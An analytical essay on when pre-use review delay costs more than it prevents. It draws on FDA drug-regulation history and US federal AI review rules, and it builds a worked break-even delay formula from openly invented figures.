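# How institutions decide when oversight delay costs more than it prevents

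## What a review before use does, and how waiting becomes a cost

A pre-use review is an assessment that a drug, tool or system must pass before anyone may use it. Regulators in nearly every developed country review medicines this way, and since 2024 US federal agencies have had to do something similar for many of the artificial intelligence (AI) tools they want to use. The review keeps some harmful or useless products away from people, but it takes time, and almost nobody gets any benefit from the product until it ends. Economists, doctors and patients have argued for fifty years about how these two effects compare for drugs, while the argument about AI tools is much newer.

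### A medicine and an AI tool

To sell a new heart drug in the United States, a company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It tests the drug on animals, sends the FDA a plan for human trials, and then usually runs those trials in three phases. Phase 1 checks for toxicity in fewer than a hundred healthy volunteers, phase 2 looks for an effect in several hundred people, and phase 3 follows hundreds to thousands over several years. These figures come from *Deadly Overcaution*, an article from about 1990 by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group that wants to end the FDA's veto over drugs. The company then files an application that can exceed 100,000 pages. FDA staff review it, often with a committee of outside experts, and either approve the drug or send the company a letter listing the problems. The company can then resubmit with new data.

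Suppose a veterans' hospital wants software to help doctors review colonoscopy results. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) already uses such tools. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, sets the rules in its 2025 memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. AI counts as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, and OMB presumes that patient diagnosis qualifies. The department must therefore test the software before deploying it. If the vendor will not share the code, staff can feed the software cases and check the answers. Staff also write an impact assessment covering the software's purpose, its expected benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of the data, the costs and the likely effects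 on the public. Someone in the department who had no part in developing the tool reviews the assessment, and an official then signs to accept the risk. Through a separate process, the software must also get an authority to operate (ATO), the formal security approval that a federal information system needs before it runs.

The VA requires less proof in its AI review than the FDA does for the products it reviews. The FDA insists on controlled trials, while the VA accepts "specific metrics or qualitative analysis" as support for the expected benefit. Unlike the FDA, which judges other organizations' products, the VA is judging a tool it wants to use itself, so the people waiting for a decision work for the same department as the people making it.

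The drug review system is decades older than the AI rules. Under a 1938 law the FDA could block unsafe medicines, but an application took effect automatically unless the agency denied it. Then thalidomide, a sedative sold in more than 40 countries, caused thousands of severe birth defects. The FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had kept it off the American market while she looked into reports of nerve damage. In 1962 Congress responded by requiring proof that a new drug works as well as proof that it is safe, and by requiring FDA approval before the drug could be sold. Average review time rose from seven months in 1962 to thirty in 1967, according to CEI. By the 1970s critics were complaining of a drug lag, meaning that medicines reached patients later than in other countries, or later than they could have. In 1992 Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies in return for meeting review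 deadlines. The AI rules date from March 2024, when the Biden administration issued OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The Trump administration replaced that memorandum in April 2025 but kept most of its safeguards, and gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to apply them to high-impact tools or stop using the tools. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* (2026) reported that several departments had published no update when the date passed.

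### Two errors and three losses

A reviewer can wrongly approve something harmful or useless, or wrongly refuse something that would have done good. These are known as Type I and Type II errors in statistics and the drug literature.

Diethylstilbestrol (DES) shows how much harm a false approval can do. In the 1940s and 1950s doctors widely prescribed it to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage, although no controlled trial had shown that it worked. In 1971 Arthur Herbst showed that daughters of women who took it had a markedly higher rate of vaginal cancer. In August 1974 Alexander Schmidt, then FDA commissioner, told senators that nobody could have foreseen the cancers, but that controlled trials easily showed the drug to be useless once someone ran them (U.S. Senate, *Examination of the Pharmaceutical Industry 1973-74*, 1974). Because the drug had no benefit, no risk from taking it was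 justified.

False refusals are harder to illustrate, because nobody sees what the missing product would have done. In drug regulation they also seem to be less common than one might think. J. Richard Crout, who ran the FDA's drug bureau, told the same hearing that most applications eventually succeed and that permanent refusals are uncommon. Drugs that turn out unsafe or ineffective mostly drop out during the trials, before the company applies. The political scientists Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), note that critics from the 1970s to the 1990s objected to the FDA's slowness far more than to its refusals. Counting wrong decisions therefore misses much of the dispute, because a correct decision can still come late. The economists Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*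 (2005), use a model that accounts for delay, in which each month of review reduces both the social value of a good drug and the damage from a harmful one.

Review can cost people benefit in three ways, and they are worth keeping apart because shortening a review does not fix them equally.

The delay cost is the benefit lost while a decision is pending, plus any extra harm the waiting causes. It does not depend on patients taking a drug as soon as it becomes available. CEI gives the example of misoprostol, an ulcer drug that the FDA approved in December 1988 after nine and a half months. Few people would have taken it in the first weeks, but whatever level of use it reached a year after approval, it would have reached nine and a half months sooner without the delay. For a patient with a chronic complaint, the delay postpones the benefit and means some more months of discomfort. A patient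 who dies in the meantime never receives the benefit.

A review can also refuse a beneficial drug outright. In *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an essay for the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that this error is worse than it looks because it rarely gets corrected. Doctors and researchers keep studying an approved drug and find out if it is bad, but they stop studying a drug that fails to get approval. Crout testified that refused companies usually came back with more data, which weakens this argument somewhat. It fits better where a company does not reapply.

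Long, expensive reviews also keep some products from being developed at all. Tabarrok stresses this loss too, because larger trials cost more and leave money for fewer drugs. Its size has been disputed since the 1970s. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1974 that the 1962 law had cut the annual flow of new drugs by about 60 percent, and critics of the FDA cited his figure in papers such as the Heritage Foundation's *The Drug Regulation Act*. Schmidt answered that the decline began in the late 1950s, before the law, that it also happened in England, France and Germany, and that it fell mostly on drugs offering little or no gain over existing ones. His reply makes it hard to blame the law for the whole drop. But FDA staff had graded which drugs mattered, and a multinational company that finds the American market more expensive to enter may drop a project everywhere, which would look like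 a worldwide decline. Schmidt himself told the U.S. Senate that development costs could stop a drug entirely where expected sales were small, as with treatments for rare diseases.

Similarly, a government employee who expects months of forms may never propose a tool, or may use it without asking, which is known as shadow use.

### Evidence time and queue time

Time in a review is either evidence time, when someone is learning something that could change the decision, or queue time, when the file is waiting for a reviewer, a meeting or a signature and nobody is learning anything. A twelve-month review may contain twelve months of evidence time or only one.

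Only evidence time can reduce risk, because it can help reviewers tell harmful products from useful ones. Time in a queue delays both kinds without helping anyone tell them apart, so the same products are approved, only later. If the review lets through more good than harm, a longer queue is a net loss.

Real delays can be hard to sort into these two categories. An FDA advisory committee recommended the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase for heart attacks in May 1987, and the agency approved it in November. CEI presents those six months as waste. Some of that time may have been wasted, but FDA staff also use the late stage of a review to settle the wording of the label and the plans for managing known risks, and Carpenter and colleagues treat this work as affecting safety. Without a record of what staff did between May and November, nobody can tell how much of that time the application spent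 waiting in a queue.

Trials can also take time without producing useful evidence. Schmidt admitted in 1974 that companies had run trials whose design could never have produced acceptable data, partly because the FDA had kept out of the planning. He called the resulting delay to a useful drug "a cost without corresponding benefit". A similar, long argument arose over beta blockers, a class of heart drugs. The FDA demanded long animal studies because it suspected that some of the drugs caused tumours, and Donald Kennedy, a later commissioner, defended the demand because some apparently did. The drug-regulation scholar William Wardell replied that the FDA and the American drug industry had spent about seven years re-examining questions with well-known answers, while leading research on the drugs had moved on to preventing coronary deaths and repeat heart attacks. Kennedy and Wardell agreed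 that the studies took years but disagreed about whether the results were worth having.

Kelsey was asking about nerve damage from thalidomide, and while she waited, news about birth defects came from abroad. So a reviewer can gain evidence without producing any, if people elsewhere are already using the product and somebody is recording what happens to them. For the colonoscopy software, testing it on the hospital's own past cases and watching how it performs at another hospital both count as evidence time. The weeks in which a finished assessment waits for a signature are queue time.

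### Who gets the blame

Tabarrok thinks queues and needless studies come from incentives rather than ordinary bad management. When the FDA approves a bad drug, at least some of the victims can be identified, and newspapers write about them. When it fails to approve a good one, people die too, "but the bodies are buried in an invisible graveyard". A reviewer who wants to stay out of trouble will therefore ask for one more study. Schmidt described the same pressure from inside the agency. In a remark that CEI takes from a book by the economists Henry Grabowski and John Vernon, he said that he could find no case in the FDA's history of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug, while hearings attacking approvals were too many to count.

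The AI rules could create the same incentive on a small scale. Under the OMB memorandum, an official must sign by name to accept the risk of a high-impact tool, but nobody has to sign for letting a proposal lapse. OMB partly corrects for this by telling agencies to consider the effects of not using AI as well as of using it.

The asymmetry is real, but less complete than the graveyard image suggests. Victims of a false approval can also be invisible. The harm from DES appeared 15 to 20 years later, in the patients' children. People who are waiting can also become visible. In October 1988 AIDS activists demonstrated at FDA headquarters, and patients with no time to wait became a political force that the agency had to answer.

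There is also pressure to approve drugs, and it has grown. Time reported that at the 1974 hearing eleven FDA scientists told senators that superiors had harassed, transferred or overruled them after they recommended against new drugs. Crout denied that the agency treated approvals and refusals differently, and Schmidt promised an investigation. Murray Weiner, one of the drug makers' association's witnesses, told the Senate that no human endeavour is free of risk, "least of all inaction". He wanted the agency to be bound by the scientific judgments of outside experts.

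Since 1992, user fees have also pushed the FDA toward faster decisions. A company paid $100,000 to submit an application with clinical data in the first year of the fees and $573,500 by 2004. Philipson and colleagues cite an estimate that fees came to cover close to half the cost of drug review. In return, the FDA promised a complete review of 90 percent of priority applications within six months, though a complete review can still end in a letter of deficiencies instead of approval. A missed deadline is obvious at once and could cost the agency tens of millions of dollars, whereas a poor decision may take years to show. Patient groups and drug companies had both wanted the change, but Carpenter and colleagues doubt that either group benefited as much as it expected, because drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later.

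For AI, the push comes from the top of government. In the same memorandum that sets out the safeguards, OMB tells agencies to "cut down on bureaucratic bottlenecks" and to make AI adoption a priority. An agency can also avoid the review by deciding that a tool is not high-impact. FedScoop found that the Department of Energy did this with two Microsoft Copilot products around the April 2026 deadline, which exempted them from the requirements. That may well have been correct, since a general office assistant is seldom the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But an agency that only wanted to avoid the paperwork would also reclassify the tools, and the inventory entry would look the same.

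## Setting up the comparison: the break-even delay

A review process can't be judged from one case, because it looks wise if the case is thalidomide and wasteful if the case is a good heart drug stuck in a queue. A fair comparison has to cover every tool the reviewers might see, assessed before they know which ones are harmful.

### A hundred proposed tools

Suppose a hospital system has a hundred AI tools waiting for review. All the figures are invented. Five tools are harmful, and each would do $500,000 of damage a month for six months, or $3 million in total, before somebody noticed and withdrew it. The review catches three of the five, so it prevents $9 million of harm.

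The other ninety-five tools are good, and each is worth $40,000 per month of use. The hospitals go without all of them during the review, which costs $3.8 million a month. After about 2.4 months, the lost benefit reaches $9 million, which equals the harm the review prevents. That review length is the break-even delay. A one-month review leaves the hospitals $5.2 million better off than no review, and a six-month review leaves them $13.8 million worse off.

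The same sum for a single tool needs seven symbols:

- q: the chance that the tool is harmful
- b: the monthly benefit if it is good
- h: the monthly loss if it is harmful
- L: the months until somebody would find and withdraw a harmful tool already in use
- d: the chance that the review catches a harmful tool
- T: the length of the review in months
- c: the cost of the review itself

A harmful tool in use costs h × L in total. The review prevents that loss only when the tool is harmful and the reviewers catch it, so the expected saving is q × d × h × L. The tool is good with probability 1 − q, and then each month of waiting costs b. The review pays if

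q·d·h·L > (1 − q)·b·T + c

Rearranging for T gives the break-even delay:

T* = (q·d·h·L − c) / ((1 − q)·b)

With the invented figures, the saving is 0.05 × 0.6 × $500,000 × 6, or $90,000 per tool. The delay cost is 0.95 × $40,000, or $38,000 a month. If the review itself costs nothing, the break-even is again about 2.4 months. If the harm takes 24 months to notice instead of six, the saving rises to $360,000 and the break-even to about 9.5 months. So a long review is easier to justify when a tool's mistakes stay hidden, such as slightly underrating one group's claims for years, than when a doctor would spot them in a week.

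This test only compares a review with no review, so a review can pass it and still be too long. A two-month review of these tools is worth $14,000 per tool, but if one of those months is queue time, removing it adds $38,000. The test also treats d as fixed, although a longer review may catch more, so the break-even delay is an upper limit and not the best length.

### What the inequality leaves out

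The inequality above has a precedent in drug regulation. Philipson and colleagues measure the FDA's effect on welfare by adding two products. One is the chance that a drug is harmful times the gain from keeping it out or getting it withdrawn sooner. The other is the chance that it is good times the loss from its late arrival. They assume that a drug is either good or harmful for its whole time on the market, and the inequality rests on the same simplification. But a real tool may help most patients and harm a few, or work well until the vendor updates it.

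Their equation assumes that a drug stays on the market for a set number of years after the FDA approves it, whenever that happens. A delay therefore postpones all the benefits, and the only loss comes from discounting, which means counting a benefit for less the later it arrives. The inequality instead counts each month of waiting as a month of benefit permanently lost.

Suppose a good tool will be used for 36 months, whenever it starts. At the 3.5 percent annual discount rate in *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's guide to appraising public spending, a delay of 2.4 months costs about $10,000, against about $95,000 under the inequality. The inequality therefore overstates the delay cost about tenfold for a tool whose useful life begins at approval. The higher figure is right for patients who are ill during those months, and for software that a newer product will replace on the same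 date regardless of when it started.

The inequality also assumes that keeping a tool out prevents its harm. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) drops that assumption in a model of open-weight AI, meaning systems whose trained parameters anyone can download. The model includes both a yearly delay cost and the harm that accumulates before release, since adversaries may obtain a substitute while the developer waits. Shadow use has a similar effect inside a workplace, because some of the benefit and harm arrive before approval.

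### Adding the good tools that the review refuses

So far, the reviewers' only mistake has been missing harmful tools. Suppose they also refuse 5 percent of the good ones, and each refused tool would have been used for 36 months. The expected loss is 0.95 × 0.05 × $40,000 × 36, or $68,400 per tool proposed. Subtracting that from the $90,000 saving leaves $21,600, which lowers the break-even delay from 2.4 months to about 0.6, or roughly seventeen days.

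If the reviewers refuse more than about 6.6 percent of good tools, even an instant review does more harm than good. Some real tests refuse a much larger share. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, explain that designers of drug trials usually enrol enough patients to give an effective drug an 80 percent chance of passing. A drug that works as well as the designers hoped therefore fails one time in five.

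But Crout's testimony about drug companies reapplying suggests that a refusal need not be permanent. If every refused tool returns and wins approval six months later, the loss falls to $11,400 and the break-even recovers to about 2.1 months. For an organisation reviewing its own AI tools, making it easy to resubmit may therefore matter more than getting each first decision right.

### Which figures matter most

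The table changes one figure at a time from the first example.

| Change to the example | Break-even delay |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 months |
| Harm takes 24 months to notice | 9.5 months |
| 10% of tools are harmful | 5.0 months |
| 1% of tools are harmful | 0.5 months |
| Good tools are worth $20,000 a month | 4.7 months |
| Reviewers catch every harmful tool | 3.9 months |
| Each review costs $30,000 | 1.6 months |
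| Reviewers refuse 5% of good tools for good | 0.6 months |

Doubling h, L or d doubles the break-even delay, as does halving b. Doubling q nearly doubles it while q is small. Since the result is about equally sensitive to each of these figures, its uncertainty depends mainly on how far off a sensible estimate of each could be. The catch rate cannot exceed 100 percent, so even perfect reviewers could justify a delay of less than four months. But for a new kind of tool, an estimate of q, h or L could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

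False refusals make the break-even delay much more sensitive, because it then depends on the difference between two similar sums. With $68,400 already lost to refusals, lowering the monthly harm from $500,000 to $450,000 cuts the break-even delay from 0.6 months to 0.3. If the monthly harm is below $380,000, a review of any length costs more than it saves.

A catch rate measured in a small pilot can overstate what a safeguard will catch at full scale. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) illustrates this with an invented payment system whose staff can check 600 cases a day and catch 85 percent of the bad ones they check. In a pilot with 300 cases a day, they check everything. At the planned 1,644 cases a day, they can check only a sample, and the share of all bad cases they catch drops to 31 percent. These are checks on single transactions, but a review of a whole tool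 before use can go wrong in the same way if reviewers test it on a few easy cases and then approve it for many hard ones. Srivastava recommends crediting a safeguard only with the low end of the results from live tests at the intended scale.

When a figure is known only within a factor of ten, it helps to calculate the value at which the decision would change. The UK government calls this a switching value and requires at least one for any option that officials recommend. Suppose a bad tool causes between $200,000 and $2 million of harm a month, and ignore false refusals. A seven-month wait, about the 210-day average for a federal security approval, is worthwhile only if the harm exceeds about $1.5 million a month. That threshold is inside the range, so reviewers can't tell whether the wait is worthwhile. A three-week review is worthwhile if the harm exceeds about $150,000 a month, which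 is below the whole range. Reviewers could therefore settle the question by studying the harm more closely or by shortening the review until its threshold falls below the range.

Reviewers who have to choose a single figure should use the average of the possibilities, not the most likely one. If $200,000 and $2 million are equally probable, the average is $1.1 million, which gives a break-even of 5.2 months. A reviewer who used the geometric mean, about $630,000, would get 3.0 months and undervalue the review. Averaging h and L separately can also mislead, because if the most damaging tools take longest to find, as DES did, the average of h times L is larger than the product of their averages.

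*Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses the same method when a study has measured a tool's benefit but not the harm from a mistake. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, management consultants attempted a task chosen to be beyond the AI model GPT-4. Without it, they took 37.7 minutes on average and got the answer right 84.5 percent of the time. With GPT-4 and a short guide to prompting, they took 26.2 minutes and got it right 60 percent of the time. This saved 11.5 minutes but raised the error rate by 24.5 percentage points, which works out to 47 minutes saved per extra error. So the help was worth having only if a consultant could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than 47 minutes, which is longer than the whole task took unaided. Current models are far better than GPT-4, so the 47-minute figure is out of date, but the same calculation works for any tool.

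Switching values can also show when a published result is less secure than it looks. Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster reviews under the 1992 user-fee law and its renewal were worth $18 billion to $31 billion, which they converted into 180,000 to 310,000 years of life by valuing each year at $100,000. They then tested whether harm could cancel the gain. Attributing to the law the harm from every drug approved after 1992 and later withdrawn, and assuming those drugs had done no good, they got 56,000 years lost, less than a third of the gain. But the paper cites estimates of up to $300,000 for a year of life. At that value, the gain shrinks to between 60,000 and 103,000 years, which still exceeds the loss, but only barely at the low end.

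The people who supply the figures may also be biased. The UK government tells officials to use their organisation's past forecasting errors to correct for optimism bias, the tendency to expect larger benefits, lower costs and quicker delivery than a project achieves. A department that wants a tool will probably overstate b, which exaggerates the losses from waiting. Reviewers may underestimate how long they will take, which has the opposite effect.

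### When the people harmed are not the people who gain

A single sum adds everyone's gains and losses together, so small gains for many people can hide large losses for a few. Montazerhodjat and Lo raise this problem for drugs. Their method partly addresses it by letting the harm assigned to each error, approving an ineffective drug or rejecting an effective one, vary with the disease. Regulators normally accept a 2.5 percent chance of approving a drug that does not work. Montazerhodjat and Lo calculate that the best threshold is 27.9 percent for pancreatic cancer, where patients have almost no alternative, and 1.2 percent for prostate cancer.

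That approach suits drugs because the patient who might benefit is usually also the one who risks the side effects. With AI tools in government, the people who benefit are often not the ones at risk. If software screens applications for benefits, the agency saves staff time and most applicants get a quicker answer, but anyone it wrongly rejects loses an income.

One reply is to give more weight to money lost by poorer people. The UK government calculates the weight by dividing the national median income by the group's median income and raising the result to the power 1.3. For a group on half the national median, the weight is about 2.5. If all the harm in the first example falls on such a group and all the benefit goes to people on the median, the break-even delay rises from 2.4 months to about 5.8. If the same people get both the harm and the benefit, the weights cancel and the break-even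 stays at 2.4 months. Officials must show the weighted result beside the unweighted one.

The United States tried weights but later dropped them. Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough* reports that OMB finished revising Circular A-4, its instructions on regulatory analysis, in November 2023, and that the government rescinded the revision in January 2025. The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) says the revision generally made regulation look better than before, which helps explain why opponents of regulation disliked it.

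Some specialists in benefit-cost analysis also resisted the weights. The economist Viscusi argues that they do not reflect how society values different people's gains, and cites a letter in which every past president of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis opposed them. Fraas, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation*, point to problems with the models and data. But the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, in *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025), defends weights as a workable way to remove a bias against people on low incomes.

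The more basic problem for AI tools is that these weights depend only on income. People with a rare condition may be no poorer than anyone else, so if a diagnostic program fails on them, the formula gives their losses no extra weight. Weighting also doesn't compensate the people who are harmed. It only counts their losses more heavily in a total that may still go against them.

### Rights and prohibited uses

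Some people reject this calculation altogether where rights are involved. They would say that if software cuts off somebody's disability payments without a fair hearing, the time it saves others is no justification, however many of them there are. The inequality can't represent this view because it requires a finite value for h, and with enough beneficiaries the total benefit can exceed it.

The usual answer is a floor, a set of uses or failures that no benefit can justify. Srivastava's framework has separate gates for risk and value, and a tool must pass both before it can expand. High expected benefits cannot make up for failing on risk, and an outright prohibition overrides everything else. In one of the invented scenarios, the design that offers the most value fails the risk check and a smaller version passes, so keeping the floor means giving up the extra value. OMB's minimum practices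 for high-impact AI are partly a floor too, since an agency must test a tool however useful it expects the tool to be.

A floor works best for whole categories, such as a ban on covert surveillance of a protected group, and less well for errors. Any system that decides benefit claims will sometimes wrongly refuse one, as will the clerks it assists, so a rule against any chance of wrongful refusal would also forbid the existing process. In practice, the people writing the floor end up choosing a tolerable rate of error, which means accepting some harm in exchange for the system's benefits. Srivastava's risk check, for instance, allows an expected loss of $300,000 a year in the payment example, though this threshold is a prototype and still needs field testing. Delay can also damage rights. A claimant who waits a year for a hearing that better software would have brought forward has the same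 kind of complaint as one the software wrongly refused.

### Harms too large for the sum

Suppose each tool in the first example also has a tiny chance of causing a $10 billion disaster, and the review would catch 60 percent of those too. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the break-even rises from 2.4 months to about 4. If it is 1 in 10,000, the break-even is about 18 months. Nobody could tell those two probabilities apart for a new tool, yet the break-even depends far more on which one is used than on the careful estimates of everything else. The UK government warns that the usual ranges and confidence intervals often miss rare, extreme outcomes.

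The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) shows how far the calculation can go in the other direction when the benefit is also huge. Bostrom considers whether to launch AI far more capable than people, counting only the interests of people now alive. They have about 40 years left on average, but could expect about 1,400 if a successful launch kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching at once would then raise average life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone is below about 97 percent.

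That result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. Bostrom then weighs safety research that lowers the risk over time against the 170,000 people who die every day in the meantime, and usually finds that the best delay is between nothing and a few years. He also notes that very long delays can be worthwhile if future generations count. Two people who agree on every probability could therefore differ by centuries on the best delay if only one of them counts future generations.

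Because of this, some analysts handle irreversible harm separately from the calculation. The UK government suggests real options analysis for projects that are uncertain and hard to undo, which means designing them so that officials can change course as they learn. It adds that the method still needs probabilities, and that these can make the analysis look more precise than it is. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) avoids the need for them. It proves that a cap on how fast a technology may scale up, adjusted as evidence comes in, gives the best worst-case guarantee, however the developer learns about the technology's dangers. A regulator can also keep to such a cap without having to bind itself in advance.

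Under the guarantee, a technology that turns out to be safe spreads more slowly than it should. A cap helps most when harm grows with the scale of use, and does little against a system that could cause a disaster the first time somebody runs it. Treating irreversible harm separately does not always favour caution. A patient who dies while a hospital waits to approve a good diagnostic tool has also suffered irreversible harm, so a rule that protects only against the tool's own irreversible mistakes is biased towards delay.

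## Estimating the benefits lost while a decision is pending

Reviewers can't directly observe b, the monthly benefit of a good tool, because the people waiting for the tool don't have it yet. Reviewers have to infer b, usually from people elsewhere who already use the tool or from what buyers pay once it arrives.

### Comparing two countries

Britain and the United States had similar standards of medical practice and large drug industries, so the drugs available in Britain indicated what American patients were missing. Wardell (1973), in *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, compared the drugs that reached each country from 1962 to 1971. Nearly four times as many were available only in Britain as only in the United States. Drugs that reached both countries at different times came to Britain first about twice as often as they came to the United States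 first.

Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, describes how Wardell tried to estimate the benefit of the drugs as well as count them. Wardell read the medical evidence on most of the drugs and surveyed British and American doctors. British doctors thought the drugs important, while American doctors had mostly not heard of them. In *Therapeutic implications of the drug lag* (1974), Wardell concluded that Britain had gained on balance, although new drugs had done more harm there. He admitted that few methods or data existed for measuring benefit. Britain also monitored drugs more closely after launch, so his result is better evidence for early approval combined with close monitoring than for early approval alone.

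The FDA first replied that Americans were losing no benefits. In 1973 Henry Simmons, then head of its drug bureau, told senators that American doctors were as able as doctors anywhere to treat every condition that responds to drugs. Seidman points out that this was close to circular, because Simmons counted only drugs "known to be safe and effective", and the FDA decided which those were. His successor, Crout, withdrew the claim in 1974 but described the missed gains as modest improvements in effectiveness, safety and convenience.

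Crout's answer affects b, because a new drug's benefit is how much better it is than the best drug patients already have. A new drug can be much better for some patients even if it is no better on average. For example, if two drugs each help a different half of patients, having both available helps everyone.

Wardell's best-known estimate, made in 1979 in *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies*, is that the beta blocker practolol would save at least 10,000 American lives a year if doctors could get it and it were "used optimally" in heart attack patients. Because the estimate assumes optimal use, the figure is a ceiling. It would fall to 3,000 if only 30 percent of suitable patients received the drug. American doctors also had propranolol, another beta blocker, so any lives it could have saved should be subtracted from the total, although practolol suited some patients with asthma or heart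 failure who could not take propranolol.

Practolol could also cause serious reactions in the eyes, the skin and the lining of the abdomen. Because of these, investigators ended early the large trial reported in *Improvement in prognosis of myocardial infarction by long-term beta-adrenoreceptor blockade using practolol* (1975), with 3,038 of a planned 4,000 patients enrolled. Wardell knew about the reactions and thought the harm small and controllable next to the lives saved. He may have been right about heart attack patients. But for a drug like this, b has to be net of the injuries the drug causes when doctors use it well.

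Americans later still waited longer than Britons for new drugs, but the gap in which drugs were available at all had narrowed. *The drug lag* (1989), which covers 1977 to 1987, reports that Britain was first with 114 drugs and the United States with 41. It also reports that 70 drugs were available only in Britain and 54 only in the United States, a much smaller difference than Wardell's ratio of nearly four to one.

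### Valuing drugs by what doctors buy

Peltzman wanted to put a single dollar figure on the whole 1962 law. He first estimated how many new drugs the United States would have had without it. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan 2021) gives his estimate as 41 a year, compared with the 16 that were introduced. Peltzman then had to decide whether the other 25 would have been worth having, since the law was supposed to keep out useless drugs.

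Peltzman's test used sales. He reasoned that if drug companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, doctors would have bought a lot of a new drug at first and less once they learned better. He found little difference between demand soon after launch and demand four years later, so he concluded that doctors had wasted little money on useless drugs. He estimated that the law saved patients about $100 million a year on such drugs, but cost them $300 million to $400 million in lost drugs and lost information and about $50 million more through weaker competition. He compared the net loss of $250 million to $350 million a year to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on prescriptions.

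The sales test works only if doctors learn from experience. Seidman doubts that they learn much without large controlled experiments, and the doctor neither pays for the drug nor takes it. DES is a problem for Peltzman because doctors kept prescribing it for years. A useless drug that keeps selling can't be distinguished from a good one in his data. Still, the true saving on useless drugs would have to be 3.5 to 4.5 times his estimate to cancel the net loss.

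He also had to show that the law caused the fall in new drugs. Critics inside and outside the FDA thought that companies might simply have used up the easy discoveries. In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, Grabowski and Vernon tried to separate the two explanations by again comparing the United States with Britain, because a shortage of ideas would affect both countries, while the American law would mainly affect the United States. Research spending per new drug rose in both countries, so discovery probably was getting harder. But it rose more in the United States, and they estimated that regulation alone had roughly doubled the cost of a new drug there.

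Britain was not a clean control, however, because American companies had started launching drugs abroad first. In the same data, American laboratories had discovered 57 of the new drugs launched in Britain between 1960 and 1962, and only six of those reached American patients later than British patients or not at all. Between 1972 and 1974, 18 of the 28 American discoveries did. Each launch delayed in America lowered the American count for that year without lowering the British one, so a simple comparison of yearly counts treats some late drugs as if nobody had ever developed them.

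### Whose delay it is

A regulator controls only part of the drug lag. The *Health Affairs* study *Review Times For New Drugs And Submission Delays* measures the parts separately for 241 drugs that American or European regulators approved between 2014 and 2018. Its data run to the end of 2022 and also cover Canada, Australia and Japan.

Median review time ranged from 9.2 months in Japan to 14.1 months at the European agency, with the FDA at 9.6 months. Submission delay is the time between a company's first application anywhere and its application to a particular regulator. The median delay ranged from zero at the FDA to 18.5 months in Australia. Companies applied to the FDA first for 70 percent of the drugs and to Australia first for none. Even an instant Australian review would not have removed the submission delay.

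Companies tended to apply sooner in larger markets. They also applied about six months earlier, on average, for drugs of moderate or high therapeutic value than for drugs of low value. Multiplying the average lag by the average benefit of a drug therefore overstates the loss, because the drugs that arrive latest tend to add the least benefit.

The Australian figure is the weakest, since the submission date was missing for 71 of 151 approved drugs, although filling the gaps with estimates gave similar results. The study also can't show why companies waited. Outside the United States, public bodies judge whether a new drug is worth its price, and a company that expects a poor verdict may delay its submission. Some of the submission delay could therefore come from government payment decisions, and a faster safety review would not shorten that part.

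### Products that nobody develops

If companies avoid fields where approval is slow, part of the harm from delay falls on patients whose drugs were never developed. Chorniy, Bailey and colleagues (2019) looked for this effect in *Regulatory Review Time and Pharmaceutical R&D* by comparing disease categories. They measured how long the FDA took to review the 171 drugs it approved from 1999 to 2005, then counted the drugs in development for each category in 2006. The average review took 466 days. Categories where reviews had taken about 78 days longer had about one fewer drug in development, against an average of nine.

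A difficult disease could cause both long reviews and few drugs, even if companies ignored the FDA's speed. Chorniy and colleagues tried to account for this by controlling for deaths and illness from each disease and for complexity, using the length of the FDA's review documents as a proxy. They also cite research that attributes much of the difference in speed between FDA divisions to staffing and efficiency.

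That research found that the cancer division took under 200 days and the neurology division nearly 600. Cancer also dominated the list of drugs in development, with 267 for solid tumours and 106 each for breast and prostate cancer. But companies may have crowded into cancer because the science was promising and the prices high, which would produce the same correlation between shorter times and more drugs in development.

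Chorniy and colleagues also describe an earlier study by John Vernon and others of research spending at seven large companies during the 1990s, as reviews got faster. A 10 percent cut in approval time was associated with a 0.9 to 1.7 percent rise in spending. By that estimate, a review 78 days longer than average would cut spending by about 1.5 to 2.8 percent, whereas losing one drug in nine is an 11 percent cut. Spending and drug counts need not move together, and the earlier study had only nine yearly observations. Still, the two results suggest that delay deters development, though the size of the effect is uncertain by a factor of four or more.

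### How one year becomes $10 trillion

Philipson (2026), in *The FDA's New Leaders Can Unleash Innovation*, argues that cutting a year from the FDA's decade-long approval process would create about $10 trillion in value. Philipson is an economist who co-wrote the study of the user-fee law, and the free-market group Unleash Prosperity published the report behind the figure. The group's summary, *Trump Can Win the Race To Cure Deadly Diseases* (2026), puts the value of speeding up development by one to six years at $10 trillion to $49 trillion.

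The headline figure for one year seems to come from a simple calculation. Americans spent about $676 billion on medical products in 2024, and Philipson estimates their value to patients at around 15 times the price. Multiplying the two gives $10.1 trillion, almost exactly that figure.

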